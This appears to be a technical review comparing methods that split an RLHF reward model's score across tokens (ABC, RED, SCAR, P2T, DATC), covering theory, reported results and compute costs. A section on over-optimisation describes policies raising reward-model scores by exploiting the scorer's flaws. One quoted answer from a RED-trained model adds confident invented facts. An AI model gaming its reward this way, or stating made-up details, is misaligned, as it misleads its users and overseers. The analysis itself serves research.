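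Any sum-preserving split that spreads the reward out has some of this effect, even if it contains no information about individual words. With equal shares, a token 200 places from the end of a 201-token response receives about 20 shares of $1/201$, or a tenth of the score, which is nearly 3,000 times the weight it would receive from the terminal reward. The policy learns only whether the whole response was good, but this doesn't require a trained critic. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that equal shares kept training stable on long responses, where runs with the terminal reward often failed.

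Setting $\lambda = 1$ also lets the terminal reward reach every token at full weight, without splitting the score, though the estimates are noisier. A comparison at $\lambda = 0.95$ alone therefore can't show how much of a method's gain comes from crediting the right tokens rather than from avoiding the decay of the terminal reward.

### What the critic has to learn

RED also changes the critic's target from the expected final score, $V$, to $V - \Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the prefix score. If the prefix score always equaled the expected final score, this target would be zero everywhere. In practice, the critic has to learn the reward model's errors on unfinished text.

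A critic can easily learn an error that is constant or changes slowly from token to token. Nikulkov measured large jumps in score between neighbouring tokens in ordinary reward models, which suggests a much harder target. But these jumps aren't random, because the reward model always gives the same score to the same text. A sufficiently good critic could learn them, and they would then cancel out of the advantages.

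Wiewiora's equivalence has a close counterpart in PPO. Suppose we keep the terminal reward and use a critic that outputs the prefix score at every position. Its errors are

$$\delta_t = 0 + p_t - p_{t-1} \quad (t < T), \qquad \delta_T = p_T - p_{T-1},$$

which are RED's token rewards. The advantage estimates are therefore identical to those from RED with a critic that outputs zero, for every $\lambda$. A developer who starts the critic from the reward model's weights, including its head, already has such a critic. Ouyang and colleagues initialised their critic from the reward model in 2022, so standard RLHF may start with much of the signal that RED adds.

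The two set-ups stay equivalent throughout training in Wiewiora's table, where each state has its own entry. They diverge with a neural critic because it shares its weights across all states, so an update that improves its prediction for one text can spoil the prefix scores it started with for another. RED keeps those scores fixed in the reward and lets the critic learn only the correction. Using both set-ups together would count the prefix scores twice at first. Every reward before the last would come with an equal change in the critic's prediction, so the estimates would be wrong until the critic had unlearned its starting values.

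Li and colleagues also think that RED benefits from subtracting the prompt's score $p_0$. They compare the subtraction to an optimistic or pessimistic starting value, and say it encourages exploration on prompts with positive scores and caution on the others. They tested RED against the variant that adds $p_0$ back in equal parts. On question answering with LLaMA, RED reached an average reward of 3.48 on the test prompts, compared with 2.77 for the variant. On the training prompts, the two were almost equal, at 3.35 and 3.34. Exploration takes place on the training prompts, so an effect on exploration is doubtful. Another reason for doubt is that the prompt's score enters only the first token's reward, and the critic can learn it from the prompt.

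Chan and colleagues attribute ABC's faster learning to lower variance. When part of the reward arrives early, less of the total is uncertain at each point, so the critic's targets vary less and it learns them sooner. In their dialogue runs, the critic's loss was much lower with ABC than with the terminal reward. Part of the drop may reflect smaller numbers to predict, as with Koo and colleagues' similar result. With a retrospective split, a more accurate critic can still be predicting a misleading quantity.

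### What the noise test covers

To support their claim that the split needn't be accurate, Li and colleagues added noise to RED's rewards. They added a separate random number to the reward of each token before the last, drawn with the same standard deviation as the response's token rewards. They then subtracted the sum of these numbers from the last token's reward, so the total stayed the same. RED still beat the terminal reward at the highest noise level.

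The noise is unrelated to the words, so it averages out and no token gains from it in the long run. If the critic can't predict the noise, each early token's advantage estimate has a random error of about 3.2 times the noise in a single reward at $\lambda = 0.95$. The test therefore shows that training can tolerate imprecise rewards, but it doesn't cover errors that depend on the text, such as credit that moves from one word to another when a later word changes. In the "not new" example, the totals are correct and there is no noise, but the update still goes in the wrong direction.

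### RED with RLOO

RLOO has no critic and no GAE, so neither explanation applies to it. In its usual form, it compares the total rewards of several responses to the same prompt. RED subtracts the same $p_0$ from each total, so the differences between them stay the same. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, a prompt score of 0.5 changes the totals to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5, but the advantages are still about −2.7, −1.3, 0 and 4. GRPO's advantages also stay the same, since shifting all the scores changes neither their differences nor their standard deviation. ABC doesn't change the totals, so it too would have no effect.

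Yet Li and colleagues report different results for the three versions. On question answering with LLaMA, the average test reward was −0.08 with plain RLOO, 0.25 with RED and −0.72 with ABC. On the training prompts, plain RLOO scored higher than RED, 1.26 to 0.30. They found that RED gave smaller gains with RLOO than with PPO, and suggest that RLOO depends heavily on the quality and diversity of the samples it compares.

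Their description doesn't settle where the differences come from. They write out the PPO update in full, but for RLOO they give only the source of the algorithm and the number of samples per prompt, which is four. If they used whole-response totals, the differences are variation between runs. If they added up the rewards from each token onwards, RED can make a real difference. Token $t$ in response $i$ would then have a return of

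$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \tilde r_{i,k} = r(x, y_i) - p_{i,t-1},$$

where $p_{i,t-1}$ is the prefix score just before the token. Subtracting the average total of the other responses gives the usual RLOO advantage plus $p_0 - p_{i,t-1}$. This extra term doesn't depend on the token that the policy is about to choose, so it introduces no bias. It works as a baseline: if a response was already going well before token $t$, that token gets less credit for the high final score. The estimates become less noisy if prefix scores predict final scores well, and noisier if they don't.

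The same change would be riskier with ABC. Its return from token $t$ onwards is the score times the attention on the remaining tokens, and that attention can depend on what the policy writes next.

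## What training runs on sentiment, summaries and dialogue show

RED leaves the advantages unchanged in theory, while ABC and SCAR can push an update in the wrong direction even with a perfect critic. How much either fact matters in practice depends on the reward model, the critic and the text. The papers on all three methods compare language models trained with PPO on the split rewards with models trained with PPO on the terminal reward.

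| | ABC | RED | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | film reviews, summaries, dialogue | question answering, summaries, helpful and harmless replies | film reviews, summaries, dialogue |
| Policies | GPT-2, GPT-J 6B, OpenLLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-2, Pythia 1B, OpenLLaMA 7B |
| Main measure | average reward during training | reward on test prompts | reward on test prompts |
| Repeated runs | ten for film reviews | not stated | five |
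| Judges | AlpacaEval | GPT-4, 20 people | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo |

### ABC and SCAR on the same three tasks

In the film-review task, the policy continues the opening of a review, and a classifier scores how positive the result is. In the summary task, the policy condenses Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In the dialogue task, the policy writes a single reply to a prompt from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

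Cao and colleagues reused Chan and colleagues' code for film reviews and dialogue, with the same reward models. They had trouble reproducing the summarisation results, so they switched to other code and trained a smaller policy and a new reward model. The new reward model ranked about 74% of validation pairs correctly. Because the two papers used different reward models for summarisation, their summary scores are on different scales.

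| Task | Paper | Terminal reward | Equal shares | Proposed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | ABC | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Film reviews | SCAR | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | ABC | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Summaries | SCAR | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | ABC | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |
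| Dialogue | SCAR | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

The ABC figures, given with 95% confidence intervals, are averages over all of training, so a method that learns quickly scores well even if the others catch up later. On film reviews, ABC needed fewer than half the steps to match the best reward achieved with the terminal reward. It also finished higher and varied less between runs. On summaries, the confidence intervals overlap.

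The film-review score is the classifier's logit for "positive" minus its logit for "negative". A score of 7.21 means the classifier assigns a 99.93% probability to the review being positive, and 8.32 means 99.98%, so the gain makes no visible difference to the sentiment of a typical review. It could still matter if the lower average includes some reviews that remained negative. The task is a convenient test of how fast a method optimises a score, but it doesn't measure how well the reviews read.

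For dialogue, Chan and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares two systems' answers to a fixed set of questions. The ABC model won 69.32% of its comparisons with the terminal-reward model, with a margin of error of 1.62 points. That margin is about one standard error for 800 comparisons between two finished models, so it doesn't cover differences between training runs. Chan and colleagues call the dialogue experiment a proof of concept because they had far less computing power than the developers of modern assistants.

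SCAR had the highest test reward on all three tasks, ahead of ABC as well as the two baselines in the table. Judges also preferred its responses, by smaller margins:

| SCAR against | Summaries (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Dialogue (GPT-4 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 61.2% | 56.3% |
| ABC | 60.3% | 54.9% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 responses, so its margin of error is roughly three points. As with ABC, this margin accounts only for the choice of prompts.

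### RED on question answering and summaries

Li and colleagues ran PPO with the terminal reward, with ABC and with RED. For question answering they used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. They also had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won and lost; nearly all the rest were ties.

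| Task, base model | Reward: start | Terminal | ABC | RED | GPT-4: terminal | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 | 33.5–31.5 | 28.5–31.5 | 59.5–20.5 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 | 38.0–25.5 | 28.0–52.5 | 44.5–31.5 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | −1.014 | 4.155 | – | 4.504 | 28.5–22.0 | – | 33.5–28.5 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 56.5–41.5 | 60.5–39.0 | 65.5–32.5 |
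| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 | 79.0–19.5 | 78.5–21.5 | 78.5–21.5 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | −3.022 | 0.623 | – | 1.668 | 61.5–30.5 | – | 67.0–23.0 |

Training with RED earned more reward than training with the terminal reward in all six comparisons, but GPT-4's judgements were more mixed. Measured by wins minus losses against the starting model, RED was clearly ahead in three comparisons (both LLaMA rows and Qwen2.5 on TL;DR) and within three points of the terminal reward in the other three. On Nectar with LLaMA3, RED's reward was 1.66 points higher, but its lead over the starting model was only 13 points, against 12.5 for the terminal reward, because it both won and lost more often.

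The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 comparisons per row. In a sample that small, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4 also directly compared answers from RED and the terminal-reward model. With LLaMA, it preferred RED by 33.0% to 19.5% on Nectar, with 47.5% ties, and by 51.5% to 43.5% on TL;DR. With LLaMA3, it preferred RED by 41.0% to 29.0% on Nectar and by 51.5% to 46.0% on TL;DR. Assuming 200 comparisons, the Nectar differences are probably not due to chance, but the TL;DR differences may be.

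RED's advantage on Nectar is larger on test prompts than on training prompts. With LLaMA, RED led the terminal-reward model by 1.2 points in training and 2.0 points on the test set. RED scored about the same on both, while the terminal-reward model's score fell from 2.156 to 1.455, so much of RED's test lead comes from that model generalising poorly to new prompts. Li and colleagues don't explain why the two methods generalise so differently.

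People also preferred RED. For each dataset, 20 participants received ten questions and chose the best of three responses to each. They could pick more than one or say it was hard to decide. On Nectar they chose RED 42.0% of the time, the terminal reward 23.5% and the starting model 20.0%. On TL;DR the figures were 46.5%, 36.5% and 10.0%. If all 20 participants saw the same ten questions, the result for each dataset is based on only ten prompts. Li and colleagues don't say how they picked the questions.

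### Two rewards at once

Li and colleagues also tested RED on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, where a higher cost means a more harmful response. RED splits both models' scores across the tokens in the same way.

They combined the two scores using one of two rules. The fixed rule gives the policy half the difference between reward and cost, $\tfrac{1}{2}(r - c)$. The learned rule computes separate advantages for reward and cost, and adjusts the weight on cost during training. Each cell below gives the test result with the terminal reward, followed by the result with RED. For the fixed rule, we can also calculate the combined score that the policy was trained to maximise.

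| Set-up | Helpfulness | Cost | Safe responses | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, PPO, fixed | 1.675 → 1.714 | 0.674 → 0.406 | 50.25% → 54.92% | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| LLaMA, PPO, learned | 1.382 → 1.549 | −0.184 → −0.280 | 67.23% → 67.30% | |
| LLaMA, RLOO, fixed | 1.326 → 2.270 | 0.852 → 2.049 | 44.19% → 36.99% | 0.24 → 0.11 |
| LLaMA3, PPO, fixed | 14.870 → 14.242 | −0.445 → −0.766 | 58.21% → 65.28% | 7.66 → 7.50 |
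| LLaMA3, PPO, learned | 15.363 → 16.571 | 0.033 → −0.102 | 51.58% → 57.26% | |

RED improved both scores for both models with the learned rule, but it improved the combined score in only one of three cases with the fixed rule.

With RLOO, RED raised helpfulness by 0.94 points, but the proportion of safe responses fell by seven points. The combined score, which the policy was trained to maximise, also fell, because the cost rose by more than the helpfulness. RLOO lowered the combined score with the terminal reward too, from the 0.28 that the LLaMA model scored before any reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues conclude that RLOO does not distinguish between the two objectives.

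When Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to put harmlessness first, it chose the RLOO model with RED in 20% of comparisons and the one without RED in 12%, and the other 68% were ties. This result doesn't confirm the increase in harm. Either the cost model exaggerates the difference or 200 comparisons are too few to show it.

In the human evaluation on this dataset, participants chose RED with the learned rule 56.0% of the time, the same rule without RED 26.5%, and the starting model 16.5%.

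### Why ABC helps in one paper and hurts in another

ABC beat the terminal reward on every task in its own paper, but in RED's paper, models trained with ABC earned less reward than those trained with the terminal reward in all four PPO comparisons. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, the ABC-trained model scored slightly below the model it started from, and GPT-4 picked the starting model's answers almost twice as often.

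The two papers' results on summaries are close. Chan and colleagues found a gain within the margin of error, and Li and colleagues found a small loss in reward. GPT-4 rated LLaMA's summaries higher with ABC than with the terminal reward. The main conflict is between HH-RLHF dialogue, where ABC helped, and Nectar question answering, where it did harm.

The sign of the scores may explain why ABC failed with LLaMA on Nectar. When a response has a negative score, ABC gives the largest penalties to the words that attract the most attention. Film reviews and HH-RLHF replies mostly score well above zero, while LLaMA starts at −1.845 on Nectar. But ABC also failed with LLaMA3, which starts at 2.513.

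The reward models may matter more, because some may put much more attention on punctuation or late tokens than others. Training settings also differ. Chan and colleagues started with a KL coefficient of 0.2 and let it adapt, while Li and colleagues used 0.02 on Nectar, which could let the policy drift much further in a wrong direction. Nobody has tested these explanations. Running ABC on Nectar with the stronger penalty would be a simple first test.

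Two other papers include ABC as a baseline. Koo and colleagues found it better than the terminal reward on all five of their measures, though mostly by small amounts. In the SCAR paper, the judge preferred SCAR's dialogue responses to ABC's 54.9% of the time and to the terminal reward's 56.3% of the time. If the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this implies that ABC would beat the terminal reward only about 51% of the time. Chan and colleagues measured 69% on the same task with the same reward model. ABC's advantage probably depends heavily on the particular runs, since it falls from 19 points to about one between these two sets.

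In all these papers, researchers report that their own method beats the baselines, which they have less reason to tune.

### A denser reward or a better-placed one

Any split gives some reward to early tokens before the critic has learned anything. Comparing a method with an equal split tests whether it also matters which tokens get the reward.

Chan and colleagues' length test shows that spreading the reward across tokens helps even when every token gets an equal share. They forced film reviews to be 20–30, 40–60, 90–110 or 140–160 tokens long and trained several times at each length. With the terminal reward, training became less stable as the reviews got longer, and runs often reached a good policy and then lost it. The long-review runs that succeeded did about as well as those with short reviews. With equal shares or ABC, training stayed stable at every length, and longer reviews earned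 more reward. They didn't search extensively for better settings, so they allow that other settings might have made training with the terminal reward stable.

The dialogue results are similar. ABC beat the terminal reward by 0.77 points and equal shares beat it by 0.66, so only the remaining 0.11 can come from the attention weights. But on film reviews of ordinary length, equal shares did worse than the terminal reward, so ABC's whole gain must come from where it put the reward.

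SCAR's results suggest that where the reward is placed among the tokens plays a larger role. Splitting the score equally across tokens produced about a third of SCAR's gain on film reviews and almost none of its gain on summaries. On dialogue, equal splitting scored 0.76 points below the terminal reward, while SCAR scored 0.38 points above it.

This last result contradicts the ABC paper by Chan and colleagues, in which equal shares beat the terminal reward on dialogue. The papers also disagree on film reviews, where equal shares lost to the terminal reward in the ABC paper but beat it in the SCAR paper. The two papers measure different things, so both dialogue results could hold if equal shares learned quickly and then levelled off below the terminal reward. That wouldn't explain film reviews, where equal shares would have had to start slowly and finish ahead.

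Differences between runs could explain both reversals. On film reviews, Cao and colleagues report a margin of 0.86 for the terminal reward, which is almost exactly the gap between its result and that of equal shares. Their dialogue margins are only 0.00 and 0.01, but separate PPO runs rarely agree to two decimal places. These margins may come from repeated tests of one trained model, in which case they do not show how much results would vary between training runs.

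Li and colleagues don't report results for splitting the score equally across tokens, so their results can't separate the effect of a denser reward from the effect of where it is placed in this way. ABC's failure on Nectar does show that a dense reward isn't enough on its own, and that one placed on the wrong tokens can do worse than a single reward at the end.

Their noise test is the other piece of evidence, since RED still beat the terminal reward on Nectar when the noise was as large as the token rewards themselves. (The text describes the model as LLaMA, while the figure's caption says LLaMA3.)

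Adding noise of equal size to a set of rewards leaves a correlation of about 0.71 with the originals, so most of RED's information was still there, and the result doesn't show that placement hardly matters. Shuffling RED's rewards among the tokens of each response would be a better test, because it keeps their sizes and sum but removes the placement entirely. If shuffled rewards did as well as RED's, the benefit would come from the density of the rewards.

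Varying how much token-level reward is mixed with the terminal reward gives similar results. On film reviews, ABC earned significantly more reward over ten runs than the terminal reward alone at every ABC weight above 0.1. On Nectar with LLaMA, average reward rose as Li and colleagues increased RED's weight from 0 to 1. Both improvements could come from the density of the reward or from its placement.

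### Whether higher scores mean better answers

Much of the evidence so far is the score from the reward model that the policy trained on. A policy can raise that score by writing better responses or by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is called over-optimisation, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. A method that optimises the score more efficiently may also start exploiting those mistakes sooner. Chan and colleagues name this as a risk of ABC. They saw no more over-optimisation than with the terminal reward, but they didn't explore the question fully. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, an earlier version of the RED paper, warns that a policy is at high risk of overfitting to the reward model and losing some of its original abilities, and gives this as a reason for using GPT-4 as a second judge.

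As a check on the scores, the table compares the preference that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from each score gap with the judges' actual preference, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison with the terminal reward | Score gap | Implied preference | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, dialogue | 0.77 | 68% | 69% |
| SCAR, dialogue | 0.38 | 59% | 56% |
| SCAR, summaries | 2.75 | 94% | 61% |
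| RED, Nectar, LLaMA | 2.02 | 88% | 57% |
| RED, Nectar, LLaMA3 | 1.66 | 84% | 56% |
| RED, TL;DR, LLaMA | 0.004 | 50% | 54% |
| RED, TL;DR, LLaMA3 | 0.10 | 53% | 53% |

Small gaps match the judges' preferences well. The three gaps above 1.5 points, the strongest results in the RED and SCAR papers, correspond to a preference of only 56% to 61%.

Averaging explains part of the discrepancy. The gap varies between prompts, and a few very large gaps raise the average more than they raise the number of wins. But even if the gaps had a standard deviation of 3 points, a generous assumption, the implied preference would still be about 72% for RED on Nectar with LLaMA and 78% for SCAR's summaries.

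Li and colleagues call the Nectar responses human-labelled in their main text, but they state in the appendix that GPT-4 ranked them. The reward model therefore learned to predict GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judged the results. Even so, RED's two-point lead in reward model score led to only a modest lead in GPT-4's judgments. The judge's prompt may have differed from the one used for the rankings, but the most likely explanation is that much of RED's additional reward came from features that the reward model scores too highly.

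The RED paper's own example of an improved answer shows the problem. Asked about the first king of Belgium, the model trained on the terminal reward denies that Belgium has a king. The RED model gives a long, confident answer that correctly names Leopold I, but also credits him with leading the Allied forces in the campaign of 1815, which he didn't do, and divides his reign into the periods of an "Old" and a "New" Leopold. This answer is still better, but partly invented. One example can't show how common this is, but a reward model that can't check facts might well reward such details.

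These results don't show that splitting the reward causes more over-optimisation than the terminal reward would at the same score. RED may simply have optimised the same reward further. One could test this by comparing models trained with each method at equal reward, or by having a judge rate responses throughout training to see when the ratings stop improving while the reward keeps rising.

On Nectar, RED's KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the policy settled after large initial changes. Across their models, those with higher rewards generally won more often in GPT-4 evaluations and also had higher KL divergence. RED's lead might therefore come from changing the policy more as well as from changing it in better ways. A terminal-reward run with a weaker KL penalty or more training might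 have closed some of the gap.

The comparison with KL divergence is more favourable for ABC and SCAR. At almost every distance from the reference model, the policy trained with ABC earned more reward than the one trained with the terminal reward, which first moved too far away and then had to come back. Cao and colleagues found a similar advantage for SCAR on film reviews, and conclude that its gains are genuine and don't come from gibberish. A low KL divergence makes gibberish unlikely, but a policy can still learn to exploit subtler flaws in the reward model without moving far from ordinary text.

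Li and colleagues also measured how varied and coherent the responses were. On Nectar with LLaMA, RED scored 0.82 for diversity and 0.52 for coherence, compared with 0.81 and 0.51 for the terminal reward. RED's policy therefore hadn't collapsed into repeating a few high-scoring phrases.

### The case against token-level credit

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't need to model partial responses. The reward model scores only complete responses, so RLHF can treat the whole response as a single action and use a simple algorithm such as RLOO. If they are right, methods like RED fix a problem that PPO creates by dividing the response into hundreds of decisions.

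Li and colleagues trained models with both PPO and RLOO using only the terminal reward. Plain RLOO has no critic and assigns no token-level credit. On Nectar, a question-answering dataset, RLOO with LLaMA reached a test reward of −0.079, far below PPO's 1.455. But when GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the starting model's, RLOO did about as well as PPO or slightly better, with 36.0% wins and 30.5% losses against PPO's 33.5% and 31.5%. On TL;DR, RLOO's reward was 0.202 and PPO's was 0.218.

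PPO with RED did better than RLOO on both tasks. In GPT-4's comparisons, it won 59.5% and lost 20.5% on Nectar. On TL;DR, it won 65.5% and lost 32.5%, while RLOO won 51.5% and lost 39.0%. This is the best evidence in the RED paper that token-level credit helps, but it comes from one setting of each algorithm, and RLOO may have been at a disadvantage. The paper lists a top-k of 1 for generating responses, which would mean always choosing the most probable token. RLOO's four responses to a prompt would then be identical, and their advantages would be zero. The listed value is probably a misprint, because RLOO clearly did learn, but it leaves doubt about how varied the four responses were.

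A fairer test of Ahmadian and colleagues' view would also include PPO with $\lambda = 1$; Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$.

A more recent reply accepts the simple algorithm and changes only how strongly it updates each token. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, point out that one advantage for a whole response doesn't make every token's update equally useful. Their method, DATC, uses the gradient of a frozen reward model to estimate $d_t$, the change in the score if the policy made token $t$ slightly more likely. It then replaces GRPO's shared advantage $A$ with

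$$\tilde A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{A d_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. The weights are positive and average one, so the response as a whole keeps its advantage. Suppose three tokens have $d_t$ of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, with $\tau = 1$. If the response has an advantage of 1, the weights are about 1.52, 0.92 and 0.56, so the most helpful token gets the largest boost. If the advantage is −1, the order reverses and the least helpful token gets the strongest push downwards.

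Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions, starting once from a lightly trained base model and once from the official instruction-tuned version. In all four cases, DATC had a higher average than GRPO on the reward model's score and on three tests with other judges: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Both methods used the same starting model, number of samples and training settings, and differed only in how they weighted the tokens. Because the weights don't change a response's average advantage and GRPO has no critic, a denser reward can't explain the gain. Ablations also suggest that the benefit depends on matching the weights to the right positions.

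DATC's designers also ran RED on the Qwen3 base model, where it scored below DATC on all four measures. Like the ABC results in the RED paper, these RED results come from the designers of a competing method.

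## What each method needs and costs, compared with trained token-level models

Developers who have downloaded a reward model can read its attention weights and compute its gradients, but those who pay another company to score responses get only the scores, so they can't use ABC or P2T.

| Method | What it uses | Added work per response | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | last layer's attention weights at the final position | almost none | a transformer that gives access to these weights |
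| RED | the score head's output at every position | almost none | hidden states that depend only on the text so far |
| SCAR | scores only | one run for each partly blank version | sensible scores for text with gaps; a parser if the units are spans |
| P2T | gradients for the token embeddings | one backward pass | a neutral filler token; in practice, a process reward model |

RED can also work from scores alone. Developers can submit successively longer openings of the response and subtract each score from the next. If each opening adds one sentence, a 16-sentence response takes 17 queries, including one for the prompt alone, while SCAR needs 172 with a balanced tree. But the scoring service may add an end-of-text marker to each opening, which would make the reward model score it as a finished answer.

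P2T depends heavily on the quality of its process reward model. If training becomes unstable, Wu and colleagues advise first checking that the model judges steps reliably on the training data. For a less reliable model, they suggest a smaller weight on the token rewards or a weight that increases gradually during training.

### Policies and reward models with different tokenisers

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, and different model families use different tokenisers. Chan and colleagues require the policy and the reward model to share one, because otherwise a reward for one of the reward model's tokens may not match any single token the policy chose. They acknowledge that this makes published reward models harder to use, and call for a method of mapping rewards between tokenisers.

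RED and P2T have the same problem. It matters less when SCAR uses spans or sentences, because the reward can go to the policy token that ends each one.

One solution is to match tokens by their position in the text. Suppose the reward model splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", while the policy splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able". With RED, each policy token can take the prefix score of the last reward-model token that ends at or before its own end, and its reward is the change from the previous score. If the score is 0 before the word, 0.2 after "un" and 0.9 after "believable", the policy's tokens get rewards of 0.2, 0 and 0.7. With ABC, developers could divide each reward-model token's reward evenly among its letters, then add up the letters in each policy token. If ABC gives 0.2 to "un" and 0.7 to "believable", the policy's tokens get 0.41, 0.21 and 0.28. Both mappings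 preserve the total of 0.9.

With this mapping, RED's rewards no longer depend only on the text generated so far. The reward model can split a word into tokens differently depending on its later letters, so the reward for "unbel" may depend on how the policy finishes the word. The effect is small because it rarely extends beyond the current word.

Wu and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with step scores from ReasonFlux-PRM, which uses the Qwen family's padding token. The two families have different tokenisers, so they seem to have found some way to convert rewards for one model's tokens into rewards for the other's, but they don't explain how.

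### Attention code that doesn't store the weights

Many current systems never store the attention weights that ABC needs. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention save a great deal of memory on long texts by processing the text in blocks and discarding each block's weights after using them. DeepSeek-R1's responses to AIME 2025 problems average about 23,000 tokens, according to Zhang. At that length, a single layer with 32 heads has about 17 billion attention weights, which would take up 34 GB at two bytes each.

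ABC uses only the final position's weights, which are one row of this table per head. Developers can run the fast code as usual, keep the last layer's keys and the final position's queries, and compute those rows separately. For 23,000 tokens, the rows take about 1.5 MB.

### Rewards that these methods can't usefully split

A program that checks answers has no attention weights, hidden states or gradients. RED and SCAR can work from scores alone, but a checker's scores give them little basis for dividing the reward among tokens. Suppose the checker returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Every partial response that stops before the answer scores 0, so RED gives the whole reward to the answer. SCAR does the same, because blanking out a reasoning step doesn't change the answer or the score. Cao and colleagues list such checkers as a limitation of their method.

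If a program has to pass tests and fails them whenever any of its $N$ lines is missing, the Shapley value gives each line $1/N$ of the reward. SCAR would then use many queries to produce an equal split.

Some developers use a language model as a judge that writes its reasons and then gives a mark out of ten. SCAR can use the mark, but the judge has to write a new verdict for every query, and the mark may not change when one phrase is missing. Developers who run the judge themselves can take the gradient of the verdict's log-probability, as Grad2Reward does. If the judge writes its reasons first, however, this gradient treats them as fixed, so it leaves out any effect a word has by changing those reasons.

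### Operations per response

The papers don't count operations, so these figures are our own rough estimates. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 500-token input, that is about 7 trillion operations. The attention calculations add 1% or 2% at this length.

RED applies the score head at 500 positions instead of one. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this adds about 4 million operations, less than a millionth of the total. Computing ABC's row of attention weights separately takes about as many operations.

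A full backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. Half of them compute gradients for the weights, which P2T doesn't need, so its backward pass adds about 7 trillion operations. P2T also has to store intermediate results from the forward pass, which probably take up a gigabyte or more for a response of this length.

For comparison, an ordinary PPO step with four 7-billion-parameter models takes 70 trillion operations per response. The policy generates the response, and the reference model, reward model and critic each process it, which takes 28 trillion operations in total. Updating the policy and the critic once takes another 21 trillion each.

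| Method | Operations added per response | Total compared with ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| ABC or RED | about 4 million | unchanged |
| Input gradients, as in P2T | 7 trillion | 1.1 times |
| SCAR, 8 units (44 queries) | 300 trillion | 5 times |
| SCAR, 16 units (172 queries) | 1,200 trillion | 18 times |
| SCAR, 500 queries | 3,500 trillion | 51 times |

Training time may increase less than these ratios suggest. The reward model can process many of SCAR's queries at once, while the policy must write its tokens one at a time. SCAR's versions of a response also share a prompt, which the reward model can process just once if the system stores the results. Developers also often use each batch for several updates, and Chan and colleagues made ten passes over each batch in their dialogue runs. With ten passes, ordinary PPO would take 448 trillion operations, and SCAR with 16 units would raise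 the total to 3.7 times that.

Computing P2T in a single backward pass takes some care. Its formula counts only a token's effect on the score of its own step, but an early token also affects the scores of later steps, so a backward pass from the sum of all the step scores would mix these effects. Developers can avoid this by treating the text before each step as fixed when they compute that step's gradients. Because hidden states depend only on earlier text, the steps' backward passes together then cover each token only once. Wu and colleagues don't mention this problem in their description of the method.

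The extra computation also offsets much of P2T's saving in training steps. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, P2T needed a quarter to a third as many steps as GRPO, but each step also runs a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. We estimate that a GRPO step takes 15 billion operations per token and a P2T step takes 43 billion, so P2T would reach the same accuracy with 4% to 28% fewer operations. The saving in time is probably larger, because P2T needs far fewer responses and generating them is slow. Wu and colleagues do not report GPU-hours or memory use.

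### Measured training time

Cao and colleagues report the most detailed measurements of compute. In their summarization experiment, the policy and the reward model each had about 1 billion parameters. Training for 1,000 steps took 48 GPU-hours when SCAR split the score across tokens and 7 when it split the score across spans. If each step covers one batch of 64 summaries, that is about 2.7 GPU-seconds per summary for tokens and 0.4 for spans.

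In a plot of reward against GPU-hours, token-level SCAR gained less reward per hour than ABC, while span-level SCAR reached a higher reward than the baselines in the same time. The plot shows only one run of each method. The summaries are only 53 tokens long, and longer responses would need more queries or larger units. SCAR's relative compute use would also rise if the reward model were larger than the policy.

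Li and colleagues give approximate times for each training stage on eight A100 GPUs, but don't separate RED from the other methods:

| Task | Training the reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Summaries | 2 hours | 22 hours |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 14 hours for each of two models | 10 hours |

These times show how long a developer would spend training a new reward model instead of splitting an existing one's score. A splitting method would add as much time as training a new reward model if it slowed reinforcement learning by 83% in question answering, or by only 9% in summarization. SCAR's slowdown could easily exceed both figures, while those of ABC and RED would be far below both.

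### What training a token-level critic can mean

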